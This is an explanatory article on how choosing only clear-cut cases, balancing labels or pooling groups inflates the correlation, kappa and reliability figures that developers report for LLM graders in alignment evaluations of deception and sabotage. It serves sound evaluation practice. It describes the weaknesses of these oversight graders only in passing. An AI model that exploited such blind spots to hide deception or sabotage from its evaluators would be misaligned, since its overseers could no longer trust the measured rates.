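# How extreme-case sampling inflates the apparent reliability of automated AI graders

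## Automated graders and what a human agreement figure measures

An automated grader, or judge, is a language model that scores or labels another model's outputs. AI developers use graders to estimate how often a model deceives its users, sabotages a task or helps with something harmful, because these tests produce far more text than people can read. To show that a grader is reliable, a developer has people label a small set of outputs, the validation sample, and reports how closely the grader agrees with them. That figure depends on both the grader and which outputs people labeled. If the developer picks only the clearest passes and failures (extreme-case sampling), even a mediocre grader can show very high agreement.

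### From transcripts to a reported rate

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Often another model plays the user and sets up a situation that might draw out an unwanted behaviour. The grader then reads the transcript and a written description of the behaviour, and gives a score, for example from 1 (absent) to 10 (blatant). A threshold turns these scores into a rate. For example, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source evaluation tool, reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

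Cut-offs differ between evaluations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a response as misaligned if its behaviour score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, while *BLOCK-EM* (2026) counts any response scored 4 or 5. Under any such rule, a disagreement about a response changes the reported rate only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so a one-point disagreement can change the rate when a two-point disagreement does not.

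The other common output of automated graders is an average score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 test sessions per model, with a judge model that scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic warns that the scores on some dimensions reflect the mix of scenarios and mean little in absolute terms, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

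The target population is everything the grader will score in use, in its natural proportions. People label only a small fraction of it because labelling is slow and expensive. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts for that assessment, which generated tens of thousands, and Gupta and colleagues checked their grader on 40 hand-labelled transcripts before publishing results from 19,200. In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, annotators took an average of 56 minutes each to rate 60 short samples. At that pace one reader would need about 300 hours for 19,200 items, and a long agent transcript takes more than a minute to read. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the labelling rate for an oncologist at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can last several hours.

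### The agreement statistics on ten transcripts

Suppose a person and a grader both score ten transcripts from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more flags the transcript as showing the bad behaviour.

| Transcript | Human score | Grader score | Human verdict | Grader verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | pass | pass |
| B | 2 | 2 | pass | pass |
| C | 3 | 5 | pass | pass |
| D | 4 | 6 | pass | pass |
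| E | 5 | 7 | pass | flag |
| F | 6 | 8 | pass | flag |
| G | 7 | 6 | flag | pass |
| H | 8 | 9 | flag | flag |
| I | 9 | 10 | flag | flag |
| J | 10 | 10 | flag | flag |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the automated grader and the human give the same answer. It is 70% for the verdicts, 20% for the exact scores (items B and J), and 60% if scores one point apart also count as agreement. The figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a match.

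Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. The formula multiplies each human score's difference from the human average by the grader score's difference from the grader average, adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. Here that gives 74.5 / √(82.5 × 76.5) = 0.94. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, with tied scores sharing their average rank, so it measures only how closely the two raters agree on the order of the transcripts. It is also 0.94 here.

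Neither correlation reacts if a grader scores everything too high. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer the intraclass correlation (ICC) for that reason. An analysis of variance splits the spread of all the scores into differences between items, differences between raters and a remainder. Write I, R and E for the mean squares of these parts (each part's sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom), k for the number of raters and n for the number of items. The single-rater version for absolute agreement is then

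ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E)).

In the table, I = 17.11, R = 5.00 and E = 0.56, which gives an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.89. The consistency ICC drops the last term of the denominator and comes to 0.94. According to *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019), a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias between raters. There is such a bias here, since the grader averages 6.5 and the human 5.5. Subtracting one point from every grader score leaves the two correlations unchanged, but it raises the absolute-agreement ICC to 0.94 and the number of transcripts with matching verdicts from seven to eight.

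Medical researchers have long had trouble with this distinction. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a systematic review of studies of cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores used a correlation instead of an ICC. None of the studies that computed an ICC stated which version they used.

Cohen's kappa applies to verdicts and subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. It is defined as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. The human flags 40% of the transcripts and the grader 50%. If they flagged independently, both would flag 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and both would pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so pₑ = 0.50. With pₒ = 0.70, κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. Chance agreement depends on how often each label occurs, so kappa changes with the make-up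 of the sample. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets have deliberately unbalanced labels.

The four remaining measures treat the human verdict as the truth and keep the two kinds of error apart:

- Sensitivity is the share of human-labelled positives that the grader flags. It catches three of four (G slips through), so 0.75.
- Specificity is the share of human-labelled negatives that the grader passes, here four of six, or 0.67.
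- Precision is the share of the grader's flags that the human confirms, three of five, or 0.60.
- Negative predictive value is the share of the grader's passes that the human confirms, four of five, or 0.80.

The grader's labels would give a 50% rate of bad behaviour, and the human's would give 40%. The human figure is the prevalence, the share of items that show the behaviour when the human label is taken as correct.

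Published validations use a few variants. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, this weighting raised a grader's kappa from 0.64 to 0.67. Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to more than two raters and to graded scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and is 0.67 in the table.

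One grader and one person, scoring the same ten transcripts, yield 0.94, 0.89, 70% and 0.40, and a developer could report any of these figures as "agreement". Real validations show similar gaps. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an alignment evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader, the Pearson correlation with human raters was 0.84 and the Spearman correlation was 0.75. The grader and humans came within one point on 84% of scenarios, but their pass, borderline and fail categories matched on only 70%. The category match is more relevant to an evaluation that reports the share of failures, because that share is calculated from the categories.

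### What "reliability" refers to

Reliability sometimes means only test–retest reliability, which is how closely a grader's scores match across repeated runs on the same transcripts. High values are easy to get, and a grader that makes the same mistake every time still scores perfectly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders, most of them on repeated runs too. The most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, reached 0.992, but it was also the most biased by the order of the answers. When it compared two answers in both orders, the first-placed answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 19 percentage points.

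*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) validated its grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 text completions. The grader's scores were highly repeatable, with an ICC of 0.977 over three runs, but they agreed much less with GPT-4.1-mini's scores on the same completions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.627. No human labelled the completions, so neither figure measures whether the scores are right.

A grader's agreement with humans should be judged against how often humans agree with one another. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety evaluation of AI agents, two people labelled each of 160 records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and they gave the same label 80.0% of the time. The grader matched individual human labels 78.1% of the time, which looks middling on its own but is close to the human rate. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) had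 an unusually large validation set of 12,980 records, but only one annotator labelled each, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between grader and annotator is due to grader error.

Psychometrics, the theory of measurement behind mental tests, has a narrower definition. An observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the variance of the true scores as a share of the variance of the observed scores:

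reliability = var(true) / (var(true) + var(error)).

An item's true score is the average score the grader would give it over endless repetitions, whether or not that average is correct. The variance of the true scores, which is the numerator in the reliability ratio, depends on which items are graded. A grader with a fixed amount of noise therefore looks unreliable on items of nearly equal quality and reliable on items that differ widely.

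In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models scored the answers to 29 questions 50 times each. About 55% of the variance in scores lay between questions, and 45% was the graders' own noise. Yagubyan had deliberately chosen answers of similar quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and notes that obviously different answers would have inflated the consistency. The noise variance was 0.36, which leaves about 0.44 for differences between questions. If the same noise applied to items whose true scores had a standard deviation of two points, reliability would rise to 4 / (4 + 0.36), or 0.92, without any improvement in the grader.

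### A figure for a grader and a set of items

Agreement statistics depend on the sample in the same way. Removing D, E, F and G from the table of ten transcripts raises percent agreement from 70% to 100% and kappa from 0.40 to 1, because all three disagreements were among those middle cases. The grader still tends to score a point too high, but the remaining six transcripts don't show that it mishandles borderline cases.

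Every statistic defined above describes a grader's performance on a particular set of items. It carries over to other items only if they have similar subject matter and a similar mix of positives and negatives and of easy and hard cases. Sensitivity and specificity depend a little less on the mix than the others do. Sensitivity is calculated only from items that humans labelled positive, and specificity only from those they labelled negative, so neither changes merely because positives become rarer. Both still change if the items they are calculated from become harder to recognise.

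Norman and colleagues ran the same graders on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, which collects human preferences between chatbot answers, and 0.88 on both JudgeBench and RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.47 on MT-Bench, 0.28 on JudgeBench and 0.77 on RewardBench, and it ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. These gaps show that a grader's kappa depends on the benchmark. They can't be attributed to the choice of items alone, because the benchmarks also measure different things (JudgeBench, for example, tests objective correctness).

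Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found an even wider spread with older models. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from −0.24 (worse than chance) on conversations rated for safety to 0.84 on a dataset about following instructions. They recommend validating a grader against human labels for each task before using it on that task. Agreement can vary just as much within a single task, and a pooled figure obscures this because it averages over groups of items on which the grader may do very well or very badly.

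### How developers choose the items

The most basic method is a simple random sample, in which every item in the target population has the same chance of selection. Its mix matches the population's, apart from chance variation. But a random sample contains few examples of a rare behaviour. If 1% of transcripts show the behaviour, a random sample of 200 contains about two of them, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity.

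A developer can also divide the population into strata, such as scenarios, languages or score bands, and sample from each. Taking the same fraction of every stratum keeps the population's natural mix and removes some of the chance variation. Many validations instead take equal numbers from each stratum. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, had people score 280 items spread equally over 14 settings. Li and colleagues drew 25 items from each of six benchmarks. Taking equal numbers overrepresents small strata unless all the strata are the same size in the population.

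A sample may be stratified by the scores themselves. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* balanced its 100 completions across the score range, with 33 low, 34 middling and 33 high. The ten transcripts in the table, one at each human score, are another such sample. When nearly everything in the population scores 1 or 2, this kind of sample heavily overrepresents middling and high scores. Its scores are also more spread out than the population's, which psychometricians call range enhancement (the opposite is range restriction). Extreme-case sampling goes further and takes items only, or almost only, from the top and bottom of the range.

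A developer who already has human labels can also balance the sample by label, picking, say, 50 failures and 50 passes. This makes the failure rate in the sample one half, whatever the rate in use. Balancing by the grader's labels is easier, since the grader has already labelled everything, and half the sample then comes from its flags and half from its passes. Some projects have people review only items with one of the two labels. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark on the safety of AI companions, selected for manual review 1,595 conversations that four models had labelled unsafe. Human labels on flagged items alone can show how many flags are false alarms, but not how many bad conversations the models missed.

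Stratifying does no harm, even with unequal sampling fractions, as long as the analysis accounts for those fractions. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, and people label 100 of the flags and 100 of the passes. They confirm 80 flags and find 5 bad transcripts among the passes. Without weighting, the grader appears to have caught 80 of 85 bad transcripts, a sensitivity of 94%. But each labelled flag represents 2 transcripts in the population, and each labelled pass represents 98. These numbers are the sampling weights, calculated as one divided by an item's chance of selection. With them, the grader caught about 160 bad transcripts and missed about 490, so its sensitivity is roughly 25%. Percent agreement instead rises from 87.5% to 94.7%, because the easy passes now count in proportion to their share of the population.

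Weighting cannot correct for a stratum that the developer left out of the sample. Each item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so the weight is undefined if items in the middle of the score range had no chance of selection. Labeling more items at the two ends would still leave the grader's error rate in the middle unknown.

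## Why leaving out the middle raises a correlation

Leaving out the middle raises the correlation between a grader's scores and human readers' scores even if the grader's errors are the same size on every item. The correlation depends on how large those errors are relative to the spread of the scores, and extreme-case sampling widens the spread.

### How the spread enters the formula

Suppose a grader has scored every transcript in the target population, and a developer uses only those scores to choose which transcripts people will label. Suppose too that human scores rise with grader scores along a straight line and scatter around it by the same amount everywhere. The developer's choice then changes the spread of the grader's scores in the sample, but not the line or the scatter around it. For example, people will give the same range of scores to transcripts that the grader scored 9, whether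 or not the sample also contains some that it scored 5.

The correlation depends on that spread. *Standardized or simple effect size*, a paper on how psychologists report their results, gives the relation as

r = b × SDx / SDy,

where b is the slope of the line, SDx the standard deviation of the grader's scores and SDy that of the human scores. Let both standard deviations be 2 points and the slope 0.6, so that r = 0.60. The human scores then have a variance of 4, of which 1.44 follows the grader's scores (0.6² × 4) and 2.56 is scatter.

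Now the developer labels only the top and bottom tenths of a bell-shaped distribution. The standard deviation of the grader's scores rises to about 3.6. The variance in human scores that the grader's scores predict grows to 4.68, while the variance around the line stays at 2.56, so r becomes √(4.68 / 7.24) = 0.80. The grader is no better than before, because the slope is still 0.6 and human scores still miss the line by about 1.6 points.

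For the general formula, let u be the standard deviation of the grader's scores in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the population. In the population, a share r² of the human variance follows the grader and 1 − r² is scatter. In the sample the first part becomes r²u² and the second stays the same, which gives

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A u above 1 means range enhancement, and a u below 1 means range restriction. When a sample takes a share p from each tail of a normal distribution, u² = 1 + zh/p, where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and h is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For the top and bottom quarters, z is 0.674 and h is 0.318, so u² is 1.86 and u is 1.36.

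| r in the population | Outer thirds (u = 1.21) | Outer quarters (u = 1.36) | Outer tenths (u = 1.80) | Middle half (u = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Each row describes one grader with one level of skill, so a developer could truthfully report either 0.80 or 0.27 for the grader in the third row. Sampling only the outer tenths also shrinks the differences between graders. The gap between the last two rows falls from 0.20 to 0.12, which makes it harder to tell a mediocre grader from a good one.

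The last column shows range restriction, which psychologists know better because they often study people who have already passed a selection test. In *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, scores on two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 0.66 among all students and at 0.43 among those with SAT scores above 1200. Something similar may have happened in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which tested models on Japan's national school assessment. On the open-ended questions in Japanese, the accuracy GPT-4o assigned to each model barely correlated with the accuracy humans assigned. The paper attributes this partly to the narrow range of the human figures, which were all near 25%. There were only four such questions, though, so it could also be chance.

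Alignment evaluations can produce larger values of u than a bell curve would, because most transcripts score at the bottom of the scale. If 80% of transcripts in a population score 1, 10% score 2, 5% score 5 and 5% score 9, the standard deviation is 1.9. A sample made up half of 1s and half of 9s has a standard deviation of 4, so u is 2.1 and a correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.84 under the formula. A sample with equal numbers at each of the four scores still raises the correlation to 0.78, even though it includes every score.

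### The effect in simulations and with a real grader

Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, simulated 1,000 data sets at each of 51 population correlations from 0 to 1. They compared the average correlation in the full-range data with the average in only the outer thirds or outer quarters. Using extreme groups raised the correlation at nearly every value, with little change near 0 and 1 and large increases in between. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, says the inflation is greatest near 0.5 and advises against generalising a correlation from extreme groups to the population or using it in a meta-analysis.

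The most direct evidence on language-model graders comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four ordinary answers and one from a model told to be unhelpful. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and reference labels was 0.47 on the ordinary answers and rose to 0.82 when the deliberately bad ones were included. If the formula above accounted for the whole rise, the spread would have had to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

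Landesberg also counted how often the judge put two answers in the right order when it gave them different scores. It did so for 67.6% of pairs of ordinary answers and 98.2% of pairs with one bad answer. Across all pairs, the figure was 88.2%. Varying the share of pairs with one bad answer could push the correlation as high as 0.89 without changing the judge's performance on pairs of ordinary answers.

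### The same artefact in reliability

Reliability in the psychometric sense is true variance divided by total variance, so a wider spread inflates it too. Some researchers defend using extreme groups because they consider scores in the middle unreliable and best left out. Preacher and colleagues tested this idea by calculating the reliability of the total score in different parts of the population for a hypothetical questionnaire of 15 yes-or-no items, most of medium difficulty.

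| Part of the population | Reliability | True variance | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.81 | 12.01 | 2.88 |
| Middle half | 0.42 | 2.51 | 3.49 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.35 | 1.25 | 2.28 |
| Highest quarter | 0.35 | 1.25 | 2.28 |
| Lowest and highest quarters combined | 0.88 | | |

Each tail alone is less reliable than the middle, but the two tails together look more reliable than the whole population because they are far apart. The average score is 3.01 in the lowest quarter and 11.99 in the highest, so each lies 4.49 points from the overall average. Squaring that distance gives 20.2, and adding the true variance of 1.25 within each tail gives a total true variance of about 21.4. If the error variance stays at its overall value of 2.88, reliability is 21.4 / (21.4 + 2.88) = 0.88. Using the tails' own error variance would make it 0.90. Most of the true variance in the combined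 sample comes from the gap left by removing the middle, and the individual scores are no more precise than before.

When a grader is tested only on clear passes and clear failures, a high reliability figure therefore mostly reflects its ability to tell the two groups apart. The grader may still be poor at telling a bad transcript from a slightly worse one.

### What extreme groups are good for

Psychologists have used extreme groups since at least 1900, when Alfred Binet gave a battery of mental tests to the five children judged most intelligent in a class of 32 and the six judged least intelligent. Researchers usually do this to save money. Fowler (1992), in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, describes the typical case as one in which the first measure is cheap and the second is expensive, a description that fits grader validation well.

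Sampling the tails increases statistical power, the chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. According to Preacher and colleagues, it multiplies the signal in the significance test by √(1 + zh/p), which is u again. The signal also grows with the square root of the number of labels, so 100 labels from the outer quarters give about as much power as 186 from a random sample, and 100 from the outer tenths give about as much as 325.

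The best-known guideline for choosing extreme cases is the 27 per cent rule, which is to take 27% of cases from each end. It applies when a researcher has a fixed pool of people, measures everyone in the two tails, and compares the two averages. Narrower tails increase the contrast between the groups but leave fewer people in each. Leonard Feldt showed in 1961 that statistical power peaks with 25% to 27% in each tail if the scores are normal. Fowler's simulations of nine distributions found about the same optimum for every shape except a flat one. In one of Fowler's examples, with a pool of 40 people and a correlation of 0.36, power was 0.54 with the outer 30% groups and only 0.36 with the outer 10% groups.

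A developer with 20,000 scored transcripts and money for only 200 labels can fill the whole sample from the tails. Selecting for statistical power alone would then mean labelling the most extreme transcripts available, and the 27 per cent rule doesn't limit how extreme they can be.

But power here means the ability to show that the correlation isn't zero. Hardly anyone doubts that about a modern grader, and a developer who wants to rely on one needs to know how strong the correlation is. Feldt warned researchers to use extreme groups only to decide whether a linear relation exists, not to measure its strength. Preacher and colleagues agree, and think extreme groups are best used in pilot studies. A developer trying out a new grading prompt could sensibly first run it on 20 blatant failures and 20 clean passes, because a grader that can't separate those needs fixing before anyone pays for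 more labels.

They see no justification for labelling the full range and then dropping the middle from the analysis. Doing so saves no money, usually reduces power because it discards labels, and still inflates the correlation.

### Correcting an inflated correlation

Karl Pearson published a correction in 1903, and psychologists know it as Thorndike's Case 2, after Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook. They normally use it to raise correlations that range restriction has lowered, but the algebra works in both directions. It solves the formula for r' above to recover r. In the notation of R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*,

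R = (rS/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S²/s²)),

where r and s are the correlation and standard deviation in the selected sample, S is the standard deviation in the population, and R is the corrected correlation.

Suppose a developer reports r = 0.85 on 100 transcripts from the two ends of the scale. The grader's scores have a standard deviation of 4 in that sample and 2 in the population, so S/s is 0.5. The numerator is 0.425 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.7225 + 0.1806) = 0.677, which gives R = 0.63. The grader therefore accounts for 39% of the variance in human scores in the population, compared with 72% in the sample.

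The correction also makes the estimate less precise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the reported figure runs from 0.78 to 0.90. Applying the formula to both ends gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.71, which is more than 50% wider.

Psychologists often have trouble finding S, because they would need to test the people who were never selected. Finding it for a grader takes no extra work, since the grader scores the whole population anyway. But a reader can apply the correction only if the developer publishes both standard deviations, or at least the distribution of grader scores in the sample and in the population. Preacher and colleagues had seen no recent study with extreme groups that made the correction, and *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) still gave no example 16 years later.

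A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the slope and the typical size of the scatter in points. Under the same assumptions, neither depends on how the developer chose the items. For example, if human scores in the whole population rise 0.6 points for each grader point and are typically 1.6 points off the line, the same is true in the outer tenths.

### Whether grader scores meet the assumptions

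The correction assumes that the relation is a straight line, that the scatter around it is constant, and that selection depended only on the grader's score. The first two assumptions are hard to check with extreme groups, because evidence against them would lie in the unlabelled middle of the range. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), selection can also magnify the problems caused by curved relations and uneven scatter.

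Scatter is unlikely to be constant on a scale with fixed ends. If the right score for a transcript is 1, a reader can err only upwards, but in the middle of the scale a reader can err in either direction. Even in the questionnaire example, the error variance was 3.49 in the middle and 2.28 in the tails. Suppose a grader's correlation with humans is 0.60, and the scatter averages 64% of the variance in human scores, but it is 40% in the outer quarters and 88% in the middle half. A sample from the outer quarters then shows a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.71 if the scatter were constant. The correction reduces it only to 0.69, which is still above the true 0.60.

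Graders can also make the middle noisier by bunching their scores. In *MAGIC* (2025), a study of automated essay feedback, Gemma 3 12B's scores for GRE essays clustered near the middle of the scale, while human scores covered the full range. Essays that people would place far apart then get the same grader score. The scatter in the middle can be very wide as a result, and labels from the two ends won't show it.

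A curved or broken line has a less obvious effect. Suppose human scores rise with the grader's in both outer quarters as before, but the two are unrelated in the middle half. The correlation in the outer quarters is 0.71, the correction gives 0.60, and the correlation in the whole population is 0.56. The correction is only slightly off because the middle half of a bell curve supplies just 7% of its variance. But 0.56 looks respectable even though the grader has no skill on half of the transcripts. If the pass mark falls in that half, the reported failure rate depends on those scores. A correlation across the full range, corrected or not, is therefore not a good test of a grader near its pass mark.

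Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can be exact even when its assumptions are violated, as with some curved relations with uneven scatter. But a developer can't know whether this holds for a particular grader without labels from the middle. A few dozen would be enough for a first check of whether the middle cases fall around the line fitted to the extremes, with similar scatter.

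The third assumption fails when the developer chooses items by something other than the score under test, such as an older grader's score. Le and Schmidt (2006) stress that Case 2 is right only if selection depends solely on the variable in the formula. According to *Indirect Selection*, selecting on a third variable z changes the spread of x by

u_x = √(ρ²u_z² − ρ² + 1),

where ρ is the correlation between x and z in the population. Say the old and new graders correlate at 0.8 with each other, each correlates at 0.60 with human scores, and the developer takes the outer tenths by the old grader's score. The spread of the new grader's scores then rises by a factor of only 1.56, compared with 1.80 for direct selection. Its correlation with human scores is still inflated to 0.80, because the old grader's choices also spread out the human scores directly. Case 2 with u = 1.56 corrects this to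 0.65, which is still too high. The right formula is Thorndike's Case 3, and it also needs the old grader's correlations with the new grader and with the human scores.

Running the same grader twice causes a milder version of this problem. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with two measurements that correlated at 0.90. Only 76% of the cases in the top or bottom quarter on the first measurement were in the top or bottom quarter again on the second. With a correlation of 0.80, only 69% were. A developer who picks items from one run and reports agreement from another should therefore treat this as selection on a third variable.

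If transcripts are selected by human score alone, the same formula works with the two variables swapped. Selection on both scores needs a different formula. This would happen if a developer kept only transcripts that the grader and a first human reader both scored near the ends of the scale. If the sample correlation is 0.85 and both spreads are 1.5 times the population's, Case 2 gives a population correlation of 0.73, but the two-variable correction in *Direct Selection* gives 0.70.

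### Rank correlations and the intraclass correlation

Switching to Spearman correlation does not solve the problem. Ranks in a sample always run from 1 to the number of items, so leaving out the middle does not widen their spread. But it does remove many of the close pairs that are hard to put in order. With equal numbers of items from the top and the bottom, about half of all pairs contain one item from each end.

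Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* by comparing automatic metrics for text summaries with one another, without human scores. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two metrics order the same way. The tau between BERTScore and MoverScore was 0.66 over the full range of summaries, but 0.30, 0.40 and 0.33 within the bottom, middle and top thirds of the range. Bhandari and colleagues showed that metrics disagree within any narrow band, whether the summaries are good or bad. An earlier study had concluded that they disagree about good summaries in particular.

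No general formula corrects a rank correlation, because the correction depends on the shape of the distribution. If the scores are roughly normal, a developer can correct the Pearson correlation and convert it to a Spearman correlation with ρₛ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which turns 0.60 into 0.58. This method is unreliable when most transcripts share a score of 1. Sampling weights work better in that case, as long as the sample includes some items from the middle.

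The intraclass correlation has a simple approximate correction. If the error variance stays constant, *Direct Selection* gives the reliability in the selected sample as

reliability' = 1 − (1 − reliability) / u².

For the questionnaire, u² is about 1.63, and a reliability of 0.81 becomes 0.88, as before. Rearranging the formula gives reliability = 1 − u²(1 − reliability'), so an ICC of 0.90 from a sample with u = 1.8 corresponds to about 0.68 in the population. The result is only approximate for agreement between a grader and a human, because the formula uses the same u for both. In the example at the start of this section, the grader's standard deviation rose to 3.6, but the human's rose only to 2.7.

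If the developer selects items using the same scores that go into the ICC, errors and true scores also become correlated in the sample, because some items reach the top of the range partly through lucky errors. In the highest quarter of the questionnaire by observed score, that correlation was −0.62. Two definitions of reliability that normally agree then gave −0.23 and 1.75, which are impossible as shares of variance. Running the grader again on the chosen items and using the new scores removes the random part of this problem, but not the mistakes that the grader repeats every time.

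### Pooling different behaviours or models

Even if no one chooses extreme items, a validation sample can have too wide a range when the developer combines groups with different average scores and calculates a single correlation across all of them.

Suppose a human and an AI grader score some transcripts for flattery and others for sabotage. Both average 7 on the flattery transcripts and 3 on the sabotage ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and their scores correlate at only 0.30 within each group. If the groups are the same size, pooling them adds 4 to each rater's variance and 4 to the covariance, because of the gap between the averages. The pooled correlation is then (4 + 0.3) / (4 + 1) = 0.86. It would still be 0.80 if the grader could tell the two behaviours apart but could not rank transcripts within either group.

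Landesberg found this pattern with prompts as the groups. The 0.47 correlation for ordinary answers pooled all the prompts, and it fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. These figures imply that agreement about which answer to a given prompt was better contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, also had lower correlations within prompts than across them. GPT-5.2's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

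This matters if the developer uses the judge to pick the best of several answers. Choosing the highest-scored answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. This was partly because the judge used about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs.

Pooling translations of different sentences can also change which grader looks best. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a metric that predicts a translation's quality from the original sentence alone. It came fourth in a pooled ranking of metrics for Chinese-to-English translation, because difficult sentences tend to get worse translations. When the researchers compared only translations of the same sentence, it fell to the bottom, as it should. GEMBA-MQM, a metric based on GPT-4, rose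 from seventh place to a tie for first.

The groups may also be models. Researchers often average each model's scores and correlate the averages, and a single very bad model can dominate the result. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined a 2019 competition in which 22 systems translated English into German. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. Removing them lowered the correlation for BLEU, an older metric, from 0.97 to 0.81. For summaries, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise found that correlations with human ratings were low or even negative for pairs of systems with similar scores, and almost perfect for pairs with very different scores.

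Outliers inflate the correlation only if the grader gets them right. For translation from Gujarati into English, YiSi-2 gave a high score to a system that people rated as very poor, and its correlation was −0.57. Leaving that system out raised the correlation to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the figure without outliers, since readers might then miss a serious error.

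A pooled correlation is a fair measure when the grader will be used on the same pool. Landesberg accepts it for ranking whole models across many prompts, where the grader has to detect differences between groups. An evaluation that reports a separate failure rate for each behaviour needs a separate correlation for each. An evaluation that compares two versions of a model also needs its own correlation, because their scores will usually lie much closer together than those of the mix of models on which the developer validated the grader.

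## How the share of positives changes Cohen's kappa

When a grader gives verdicts (flag or pass) instead of scores, developers often report its agreement with humans as Cohen's kappa. If a share π of the human labels are positive, their variance is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half of the transcripts show the behaviour and 0.0099 when 1% do. Balancing a sample between failures and passes increases this variance, much as sampling from the tails does for scores. Going from 1% to 50% positives can raise kappa from 0.14 to 0.80 even if the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same.

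### Kappa from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Take the human label as correct, and let J stand for sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This quantity, known in medical testing as Youden's J, is 0 for a grader that flags at random and 1 for a perfect grader. The grader flags a share q of all items:

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The numerator of kappa, pₒ − pₑ, then works out at 2π(1 − π)J, and the denominator, 1 − pₑ, at π(1 − q) + q(1 − π). So

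κ = 2π(1 − π)J / (π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)).

Dividing the top and bottom by π(1 − π) gives a version that is easier to read:

κ = 2J / (1 + J + F + M),

where F is the number of false alarms per human-labelled positive and M is the number of misses per human-labelled negative. If the behaviour is rare, M is close to zero and kappa depends mainly on F. A grader with a specificity of 0.90 raises a false alarm on one good transcript in ten. That is a small problem when good and bad transcripts are equally common, but at 1% prevalence there are 99 good transcripts for every bad one.

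The table follows one grader, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90, through five populations.

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | Precision | False alarms per bad transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 | 69% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 32% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 8% | 9.9 |

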